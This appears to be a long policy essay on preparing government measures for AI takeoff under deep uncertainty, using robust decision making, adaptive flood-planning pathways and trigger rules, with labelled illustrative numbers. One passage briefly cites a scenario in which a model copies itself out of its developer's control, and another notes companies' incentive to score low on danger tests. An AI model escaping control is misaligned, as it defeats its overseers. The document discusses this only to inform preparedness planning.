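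Planners who use models normally start with a forecast and then choose the plan that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and describes two ways it goes wrong. Either the parties argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or they accept the forecast and the plan fails when events turn out differently. Analysts using robust decision making (RDM) instead start with a plan, often the one an organisation already has, and look for futures that would make it fail. They need the computer model only to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions, not to determine which set is true.

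The work goes roughly as follows.

1. Decision-makers and analysts list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, and the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, label these XLRM, for exogenous uncertainties, policy levers, relationships and measures.
2. The analysts run the candidate plan through the model many times, changing the assumptions each time.
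3. They set a threshold for failure and sort the runs into failures and successes.
4. They look for the few conditions that best separate the two groups, a step known as scenario discovery. A statistical program searches for a short description, such as "rainfall below this level and prices above that one". Short descriptions are imperfect, so some failures will usually lie outside the description and some successes inside it.
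5. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions, run it again, and compare what each version gains and gives up. The cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

Ordinary scenario planning starts with a handful of scenarios that somebody has picked, and the choice can look arbitrary or biased. RDM produces its scenarios at the end, as descriptions of the conditions under which a particular plan fails. Because it uses a fixed threshold, RDM is a form of robust satisficing, so Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about counting futures applies to it too.

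People may also disagree about what a good outcome is, so Lempert and colleagues scored the futures on four measures in a worked example on global sustainable development. No fixed strategy proved robust, so they turned to strategies that change as information comes in.

### A water plan for Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California where suburbs have been replacing farms. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess the plan.

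RAND's analysts built a computer model of the region's water supply. They varied the future climate, how well the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology. Lempert and colleagues describe a sample of 200 cases running to 2030. For each case, the model added the cost of carrying out the plan to the cost of any water shortages. The agency counted the plan as having failed in a case if the total was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate on which it had based the plan.

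The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases, which means that it depended on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The analysts had not estimated how likely each case was, so the result does not show that the plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing.

Scenario discovery then traced the high costs to three of six uncertain quantities: a fall of at least 10 per cent in rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the amount soaking through to the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency had expected. If any one of these did not occur, the plan should have done reasonably well.

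The managers wanted to know what they had to do immediately and what they could put off. RAND compared fixed 25-year plans with adaptive ones. Under the adaptive plans, the agency would check the projected gap between supply and demand every five years and take further measures if the gap had grown beyond a set limit.

| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan | about 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly updates | about 30 |
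| Updates, more recycling, and more storage of surplus water for dry years | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every near-term improvement | almost none |

The agency chose the version with 25 failures. Making every improvement immediately would have been safer but the hardest to carry out. The analysts lacked good cost figures, so they could only rank the options by difficulty. RDM helped the managers see the tradeoff between safety and difficulty, but they still had to decide how much difficulty to accept for more safety.

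Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win agreement even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, because people can accept a rule for responding to a drier future without believing that one is coming. But the analysts are reporting on their own work, and the fall from 120 to 25 is a result from their model.

Most of the improvement came from updating the plan every five years. That works for a water company because aquifers empty slowly and there is time to build another recycling plant, but a fast AI takeoff could begin and end between two reviews.

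### Finding the assumptions that hold up a plan

Assumption-Based Planning, an earlier method that RDM draws on, requires only a written plan rather than a model. In 1987 RAND began helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise that looked thirty years ahead, mainly by extending current trends. Doubts about this approach led RAND to develop Assumption-Based Planning, and the end of the Cold War soon gave the Army a reason to want it for shorter-term planning too.

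*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if it were false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. Dewar's later book of the same title calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

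Once planners have found the assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail, they choose signposts to watch and two kinds of action. Shaping actions try to keep an assumption from failing, or to make an unwelcome one fail sooner. Hedging actions prepare the organisation in case an assumption it relies on fails anyway. Suppose a government's plan assumes that AI companies will report dangerous capabilities promptly. A legal duty to report would be a shaping action, and training government staff to find such capabilities themselves would be a hedging action.

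The researchers identified 23 assumptions behind Army 21, a draft of the Army's future doctrine, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and eight were unstated. One explicit assumption, that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces, was unimportant in the technical sense, because the doctrine would be the same if the Army fought alone. The unstated assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work was important, because the doctrine included no alternative if they failed.

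To find events that might break these assumptions, the researchers asked RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. Participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out the Army's new role. Fourteen of the sixteen participants finished all three rounds. The game kept them from extrapolating from the week's news, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible. The researchers matched these changes with the assumptions and chose four pairs for a workshop. In one of the resulting worlds, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

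An AI ministry could repeat this exercise in a few weeks. Its officials might ask whether one company is far ahead of the others, or whether anyone can still switch the systems off. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders were almost better at this stage than people who knew the organisation well.

In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test a newer concept, Force XXI. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, rewrote the concept as a series of statements of the form "we assume this, therefore we will do that". Assumptions without a matching action showed where the planning was unfinished. Actions without a stated assumption were more interesting, because the missing reason might hide a weakness. The Army already knew about the biggest problem they found, its preparation for operations other than war, but Army planners also judged several of the unstated assumptions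 to be both important and vulnerable.

There is little evidence that the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, so they rely on whether planners find it useful. The method also requires an existing plan, so a government that has never written down what it would do in a takeoff has nothing to test.

### A sketch of a takeoff study

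A very small RDM study of takeoff can be done by hand. The numbers, relationships and results in this one are invented for illustration. The question is when a government should build safeguards, meaning a body that can test advanced models, and the powers to act on what it finds.

| Uncertain quantity | Values tried |
|---|---|
| *T*, years until automated AI research begins | 2, 8, 25 |
| *s*, how many times faster it makes progress | 1, 4, 20 |
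| *g*, years by which the nearest rival lags the leader | 0.25, 0.5, 2 |
| *L*, lead time of the safeguards in years | 2, 4, 8 |

The combinations give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 futures. Suppose takeoff requires 20 years of research at the present pace, so that it lasts 20/*s* years, which is 20, 5 or 1. Suppose also that the leading company will pause for *g* years if necessary, since it can do so without losing first place.

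The first plan is to wait and start building when automated research begins. It fails if

*L* > 20/*s* + *g*,

which is true in 33 of the 81 futures. Scenario discovery is easy here. Twenty-four of the failures have a twentyfold speed-up, and the other nine combine a fourfold speed-up with an eight-year lead time. The date *T* makes no difference, because the work begins only when automated research does. A government following this plan would learn more from studying how long its own agencies take to set up than from another forecast of when takeoff will start.

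The second plan is to start building now, which adds *T* to the time available. Safeguards are then late in only seven futures, all with automated research two years away. But if automated research is 25 years away, the safeguards stand idle for at least 17 years, and the government may regard that as a failure too. If more than 15 idle years counts as a failure, the plan fails in another 27 futures.

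Under a third plan, the government trains a small core of specialists and drafts the legislation now, which halves the remaining lead time when automated research begins. We assume that this preparation takes less than two years and costs little to maintain.

| Plan | Safeguards late | Idle for over 15 years | Total failures out of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Start now | 7 | 27 | 34 |
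| Keep a core | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The relationships are uncertain as well as the numbers. If the leading company never uses its lead to slow down, the totals become 36, 36 and 18, and the core plan still does best. If the company does slow down but the government learns of automated research a year late, the core plan fails in 21 futures instead of 15, which suggests some of the money should go to detection.

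A serious study would use many more values and measure harm directly instead of only checking whether safeguards are late. It would also let the plan affect the futures. For example, if the plan intensified a race, *g* would be smaller.

### What exists for AI

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert makes a general case for using such methods in times of rapid change. The "Great Acceleration" is the unprecedented growth of human activity, and of its effects on the planet, over the past seventy-five years. He argues that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, and that experts who offer predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He says they should instead work with the public and decision-makers on solutions that hold up under several different models. His argument gives reasons to try this approach on AI, but not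 evidence that it would work.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies RDM's way of thinking to AI. In frontier safety policies, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state what safeguards they will adopt when their models reach certain capabilities. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. They also deal with each hazard separately. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans for cases such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories, or a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further.

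Companies have little reason to fill this gap on their own, because a firm that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha also cites experiments with games in which players must jointly pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. When the players did not know where the danger point was, their contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI companies are similarly unsure when their systems become dangerous, though with lawyers, regulators and years to negotiate, they may behave differently from players in an experiment.

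Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of scenarios. For each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file the action they would take, the threshold for taking it and the resources set aside for it. The public authority running the registry would compare the filings for gaps and overlaps. It might find, for instance, that three companies expect the same agency to take charge, while the agency expects the companies to. Participants could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

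Mengesha admits that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, or come under the influence of the firms or officials it is supposed to check. Organisations could file impressive plans they could not or would not carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they were. A minimum version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. That would be cheap enough to try, and the exercises might expose some of the plans that organisations could not or would not carry out.

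The registry is closer to Assumption-Based Planning than to full RDM, because people would look for conflicts between written plans without running a model. Neither Mengesha nor Lempert reports a quantitative RDM study of AI takeoff. RAND's examples of where it uses RDM are water planning, energy and coastal resilience.

### Whether takeoff can be simulated at all

The obvious objection is that nobody has a model of takeoff worth running. The Inland Empire analysts could draw on long experience of how rain becomes groundwater, but there is no comparable experience of automated AI research. A simulation of a million futures might therefore reflect only one person's guesses.

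In the small study above, those guesses can change which plan is best. If the analyst decides that a 25-year wait is too unlikely to include, 54 futures remain. Starting now fails in 7 of them, keeping a core in 10 and waiting in 22, so starting now becomes the best plan. If the analyst includes all 81 futures but allows 30 idle years instead of 15, starting now is also the best plan, with 7 failures against 15 for keeping a core.

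Defenders of RDM reply that planners who reject models make the same choices without writing them down. Their best example is a dispute about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to compensate them for very large losses if they resumed coverage. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money.

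RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues report that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The two government agencies had assumed that this share would be zero. With almost any other value, they would have found that renewal saved money, because more owners would have insurance and fewer would need the government to cover their losses. The simulations made it clear that the agencies' answer depended on an assumption many people considered unrealistic. Congress renewed the law.

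This is a good reply when the disputed quantity is already in the model. The share of losses that Congress pays must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the analysts could try the whole range, but nobody agrees on an upper limit for the speed-up from automated AI research. Lempert and colleagues hope for a set of futures wide enough that one of them comes close to what happens. That is hard to achieve for takeoff, and more runs won't reveal the effect of something the analysts left out of the model. It is therefore sensible to search for hidden assumptions, with outsiders taking part, before anyone starts programming.

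Simulation is still useful for narrower questions, such as how short the lead time must be for waiting to be safe. When a modest change reverses a ranking, as it did for starting now and keeping a core, planners should not choose by counting failures. Keeping a core beat waiting in every variation, but the assumption that it would halve the lead time at little cost almost guaranteed this result. A sceptic should first ask for evidence for that assumption. An official could collect it by looking at how long existing agencies took to become useful and how much they cost to maintain.

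## Deciding what to start now and what can wait

A government that keeps a small core of specialists still has to decide when to expand it. Staff hired too early may sit idle for years, but if the government waits for proof, they may arrive after the takeoff. Flood planners in London and the Netherlands have dealt with a similar problem by deciding in advance which measure comes next and what observation should trigger it.

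### Measures with a sell-by date

A sea wall protects a town until the sea rises by a certain amount, after which the town needs another measure. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) call the point at which a measure stops meeting its objectives an adaptation tipping point. The date when this happens, the measure's "sell-by date", depends on how fast the sea rises. Planners need only a rough estimate, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

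A pathway is a sequence of measures, each of which takes over when the one before it reaches its tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with a line for each measure, a terminal where it stops working, and transfer stations where planners can switch to another measure. In their illustration, the existing policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Measures A and D would then last the rest of the century in every climate scenario, while B would last only about five years. C would last the century in all scenarios but one, so choosing it is risky, though perhaps worthwhile if C is cheap and switching is easy.

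Early choices can make it harder to switch later. In a simplified study of the IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake that stores fresh water, Haasnoot and colleagues compared two ways of preventing floods as the sea rises. The government could let the lake rise too and heighten the dykes around it, or hold it at its present level with large pumps. The higher lake would also provide extra water in a drought. If the government chose the pumps, engineers would have to adapt water inlets and shipping sluices before the lake could provide that extra water.

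To know when to change lines, planners watch signposts and act when one reaches a set value, called a trigger. Haasnoot and colleagues take this monitoring system from Adaptive Policymaking, a planning method with roots in Assumption-Based Planning. The finished plan separates the measures to take now from those that can wait, and includes any steps needed now to keep the later measures possible.

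### The Thames Estuary

London has followed a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, closes to keep out storm tides from the North Sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, expects the barrier to give enough protection until around 2070. Replacing it would be expensive and hard to reverse.

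Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes how the planners worked out how much more water each part of the existing defences could withstand before turning to detailed climate projections. They thought extreme water levels would most likely rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but first tested the plan against a deliberately pessimistic rise of 4.2 metres. Later research reduced the upper figure to 2.7 metres, but their near-term advice stayed the same because every route began with maintaining and raising the existing walls.

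*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds before which each improvement must be finished. The "1-in-1,000 level" in the table is the height the water has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching in any year, measured from the national reference level.

| Measure | Finish before | Original deadline | Present deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
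| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | Barrier closures average 50 a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier | 1-in-1,000 level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the barrier open on more high tides.

These thresholds mark when a measure must already be working, so the trigger for starting it has to come earlier by the full lead time. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets 2040 as the deadline for choosing what to do about the barrier, because design and construction take many years and the result has to be working by 2070. If faster sea-level rise brought the 2070 threshold forward to 2060, the choice would be due by 2030.

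The deadline for that choice was 2050 until the first full review brought it forward to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The Agency had allowed twenty years between choosing an option and having it in operation, and now allows thirty. It also increased the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between ten and fifteen. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was still rising at about the rate the original plan anticipated, although more frequent barrier closures suggested raising the upstream walls sooner.

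The planners might have guessed this from experience. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) notes that the original barrier and its associated defences took thirty years to plan and build after the floods of 1953. An AI ministry has even less experience, so it should probably expect its first estimates of lead times to be too short.

The Environment Agency is paying to keep its options open. Demand for land along the estuary is high, and the Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. To make the present barrier last longer, the Agency will also stop using it against smaller river floods from 2035, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary*.

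Reeder and Ranger report that, after detailed modelling, the planners decided against storing flood water on marshes beside the river. The later review found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, and flood storage is again a candidate. If someone had built houses on the marshes in the meantime, the Agency could not have reconsidered it.

### When waiting costs more than starting

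Waiting can save money, since the measure may never be needed, but it also risks a late start. A simple rule compares the two. Let *K* be the cost of the measure, *q* the probability that its trigger ever fires, *p* the probability that the warning comes too late, and *D* the loss if it does. Starting now costs *K*. Waiting costs *qK* + *pD* on average. So it is better to start now if

*K*(1 − *q*) < *pD*.

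Suppose, with invented figures, that a body for testing AI models costs £84 million, that its trigger has an even chance of firing, and that a late warning would cost £1,000 million. Waiting saves £42 million on average, so the break-even value of *p*, the chance of a late warning as judged today, is 42/1,000, or 4.2 per cent. If the loss can occur only after the trigger has fired, the break-even chance of a late warning once it has fired is 8.4 per cent.

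A measure that the government will almost certainly need has a lower break-even point, because waiting saves little. The break-even point falls to 0.84 per cent when *q* is 90 per cent and rises to about 7.6 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent. Increasing *D* tenfold divides any of these figures by ten, so an advocate can win almost any argument by imagining a larger disaster. Sarma and colleagues likewise complain that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. The rule is most useful when people give separate reasons for their values of *p* and *D*.

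The rule assumes that starting now guarantees the measure will be ready in time, which is false if takeoff is very close. Let *r* be the probability that the measure will be late even if work starts today. Starting now can't prevent that part of the expected loss, so the condition becomes *K*(1 − *q*) < (*p* − *r*)*D*. If *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 7 per cent, starting now avoids only £30 million of expected loss but gives up £42 million of expected savings. A forecast of imminent takeoff can therefore be a reason to spend the money on a quicker project instead of starting a slow one.

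A third choice, often available, is to do the slow preparatory work now and leave the expensive part until later. Suppose that spending £10 million on draft legislation and recruitment reduces *p* from 10 to 2 per cent, while *r* is zero. The expected cost is then 10 + 42 + 20 = £72 million, against £84 million for starting fully now and £142 million for waiting. If the preparation reduced *p* only to 4 per cent, the expected cost would be £92 million, and starting fully now would be cheaper. The Thames planners make this kind of choice when they secure land for barriers they may never build.

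### From two days of work to a month

METR tests AI systems on tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every six to seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a stricter 80 per cent success rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months.

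Suppose a government will need a new institution by the time AI systems can do 160-hour tasks, or about a month of work, and the institution takes 18 months to build. The government decides to start building when AI systems can do 16-hour tasks, or two working days of work. Going from 16 to 160 hours is a tenfold increase, which takes log₂10, or about 3.3, doublings.

| Doubling time | Warning time | Institution |
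|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 8 months late |
| 4 months | 13 months | 5 months late |
| 7 months | 23 months | 5 months early |

The trigger comes too late in two of the three cases. With the invented costs above, a government that gave the two faster trends a combined chance of more than 8.4 per cent should not have waited for it. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is some reason to take those trends seriously. Even on the slowest trend, which leaves five months to spare, the trigger would come too late if officials learned of the result half a year after the company did.

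The government could choose an earlier trigger. To get 18 months' warning, it would have to act when time horizons reach about 27 hours on the seven-month trend, 7 hours on the four-month trend, or a little over 2 hours on the 89-day trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes in METR's January figures, which is past the trigger for the 89-day trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, which is past the trigger for the four-month trend. Both would still be past those triggers after METR's March correction, which reduced recent values by up to 20 per cent. On the two faster trends, the time to start was before the spring of 2026.

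The more awkward problem is that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A government using this signpost could see that the trigger had been met but could not properly measure progress towards 160 hours. It would need longer tasks or a different signpost, and developing either takes time.

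The 160-hour target is a guess. Thames engineers can calculate which water level will overtop a wall, but nobody can calculate the task length at which a particular safeguard becomes necessary. Reeder and Ranger faced a milder version of this problem with local ecosystems, where thresholds for damage were hard to establish. They suggest proposing a threshold, challenging it, and doing more research if the threshold turns out to matter. This is sensible for AI too, provided the research takes less than one doubling time.

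### Sorting policies by how much the date matters

Some measures don't need a trigger. Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies worth having whenever advanced AI arrives from "timeline-contingent" ones, which make sense only if it arrives early or only if it arrives late. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Sarma and colleagues expect these to last because they are institutions and do not depend on one technical approach. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume an early arrival, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which assumes a late one.

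The sorting helps, but it does not show that the first group is no-regret. Like Clark's list, it gives reasons to expect benefits without weighing them against each item's cost. In the earlier regret table, "Build expertise" passed by only a small margin, which a few hidden costs could erase.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that different areas of policy should respond to different evidence. They say security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. This requires access to models before release. Security planners should also assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting is expensive. Here they don't account for any harm from intensifying an AI race, which could be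 large for computing infrastructure.

Policies on work can mostly follow observed changes in employment, wages and productivity. But a government that starts designing a benefit system only after it sees mass unemployment will be years late, so Sarma and colleagues want funding, retraining capacity and legislation in place beforehand. They acknowledge that retraining may not help if AI automates many kinds of office work at once and no comparable jobs appear. In a fast takeoff, a policy trigger based on employment statistics would be close to useless.

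They suggest reassessing plans that assume a late arrival once an AI system can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once more than half of AI research has been substantially automated. Either would be a good reason to abandon a leisurely plan, but would come too late as a signal to begin an 18-month project, since the government would probably already need the result by then.

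Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers, but they would use indicators to structure a continuing assessment rather than as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Among the indicators, the share of AI research that companies have automated is evidence about how fast a takeoff might be, and productivity statistics are evidence about how quickly AI is spreading through the economy.

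This caution makes sense for a measure such as a cap on computing power, which would do a lot of damage if a faulty test triggered it, but it seems excessive for cheap and reversible steps. A government can commit to hiring twenty more testers when a signpost passes a certain value, and dismiss or reassign them if the alarm was false. For expensive measures, the trigger could instead require ministers to decide within a month and publish their reasons.

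### Preparing for both early and late arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to how people spend their time and money. His forecast for AI able to transform the world has a median of 2038, with an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred. He says this uncertainty does not entitle a minister to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't. The minister also cannot wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it may last until only hasty and crude responses remain.

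Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI, because the world would be least prepared for it then. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. They may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department.

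His example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps some 80 per cent of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project that is certain to finish in time. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might well put the chance at 60 per cent, and the book would then have to be 2.5 times as valuable.

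Planning for advanced AI to arrive late also means planning for a world with different leaders, companies and technology. Ord would put less effort into proposals that depend on present circumstances, and avoid claims that will discredit the people who make them if advanced AI hasn't arrived by the predicted year. A government could apply this to its triggers, which should not depend on a particular company or test still existing in 2040.

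The main argument for favouring early scenarios is that less time remains to act in them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of takeoff in two years, with 1,000 people working on preparations until then, and an 80 per cent chance of takeoff in twenty years, with 5,000 people working until then. If an extra person-year matters in proportion to its share of the total work, its expected contribution is 0.2/2,000 in the early scenario and 0.8/100,000 in the late one. The expected contribution is 12.5 times as large in the early scenario, even though the late one is four times as likely.

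Ord accepts that neglect makes work on AI safety and governance more valuable now than it will be later. But work that brings in other people can outweigh this advantage. In the example, a person-year spent on training is worth more than one spent on the early-takeoff scenario if it leads to more than 12.5 additional person-years before a late takeoff. Growth on this scale has happened in AI governance, a field that the researcher Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord met him ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners.

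The calculation also assumes that an extra person-year is equally effective in both futures, but some kinds of work may achieve nothing in two years. However, much of the work aimed at an early takeoff, such as better model testing, would still be useful later, whereas a field that matures in 2036 can't help with a takeoff in 2028. This favours giving early scenarios a larger share of effort than their probability alone would suggest, though not all of it. A government, unlike a single researcher, can prepare for both early and late takeoffs.

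### How adaptive plans fail

The Thames plan's review schedule suits the slow rise of the sea. Staff check the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. If AI task length doubled every four months, it would double fifteen times between five-year checks, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. Even between annual reviews, it would grow eightfold. Sarma and colleagues call annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time.

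More frequent checks help little if the evidence stays inside companies. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories should track how far AI is automating their own research, using standard measures that they could share if coordination became necessary. They recognise that companies have reasons not to go first, including competition and the fear of attracting regulation. Even with perfect reporting, preparation that begins when a takeoff starts will finish too late if it takes longer than the takeoff. In a takeoff that short, only work that has already started, or that takes just weeks, can be ready in time.

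Signposts can also become unreliable. AI companies can profit from high scores on tests of ability and low scores on tests of danger, whereas nobody profits from making the Thames look lower than it is. Test questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish better systems from worse ones. Early in 2026 they named FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as a test on which models were still well below experts. By September its owner, Epoch AI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

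Planners who use several signposts depend less on any one of them, but they have to decide how many must agree. Suppose each of three independent signposts has a 70 per cent chance of giving timely warning of a real takeoff and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm.

| Rule for acting | Timely warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one fires | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| At least two fire | 78.4% | 2.8% |
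| All three fire | 34.3% | 0.1% |

A cheap measure can use the first rule, because a false alarm does little harm. The second may suit a more expensive measure, while the third would miss most takeoffs. These percentages are too optimistic, because real signposts are not independent. A single leaked set of test questions could distort several benchmarks together, and a secretive company could hide all the evidence at once.

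Finally, a trigger may fire without anyone acting on it. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They take this as a reason to be wary of trip wires. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to those milestones, which could equally explain why policy changed so little.

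Even though the Thames plan has a permanent agency and published deadlines, the Environment Agency's partners complained that it was not clear enough who was responsible for what, and the review had to spell it out. Before the trigger is reached, a plan for AI needs to name the official who must decide, set a deadline, and give that official the legal power to act and money to spend without waiting for the next budget.

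## Checking transparency rules and government expertise

An official who has a month to act on a trigger needs to know what is happening inside AI companies, and needs staff who can judge whether the companies' accounts are accurate. Five measures could meet these needs: regular company reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, and the hiring of technical staff. Clark, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and Sarma and colleagues each recommended one or more of these as useful no matter when takeoff comes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for all five.

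### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build the ability to write good ones later. Their argument has four assumptions.

1. Within ten years, AI might bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks.
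3. Governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with major military uses.
4. Competent institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Libertarians might dispute the third assumption. Winter and Bullock answer that even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power stations don't want private buyers to own nuclear weapons. The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could set up a good regulator in three months could wait. The Thames planners' experience supports that assumption, since their estimates of lead times grew when they reviewed them.

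The first assumption covers only ten years, which leaves out both late futures. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress plateaued, so the measures are no-regret only if they cost almost nothing or bring other benefits.

Besides the five measures, they want information sharing among agencies and allied governments, better security at AI companies, and definitions that regulators can update. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has decided what should replace them. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

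They say this programme would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. It is "radical" because they would have the government spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital.

### What reporting costs the companies

The best evidence that transparency rules can impose a negligible burden on companies comes from a proposed rule that never took effect. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring companies building the most advanced AI systems to report regularly on the results of their internal safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic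 asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports. Some conservatives objected to the use of a defence production law as the legal basis, and the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Sending the email costs little, but a company must also run the tests, pay lawyers to check the wording and deal with the consequences of a bad result. The leading companies already do most of this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law, codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. This overlap keeps the added cost low but also limits the added benefit.

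Even some free-market groups accept the burden of transparency rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or approvals before release.

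Industry complains more about having to follow different rules in different states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a report that five companies send to one office.

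Reporting therefore does well on most of the five checks. It costs little if AI stalls, and a company that already has the results can start sending them within weeks. But a later government can easily cancel it, as happened to the Biden rule. Independent audits cost more, though Winter and Bullock think the burden would still be fairly small if the rules were well designed.

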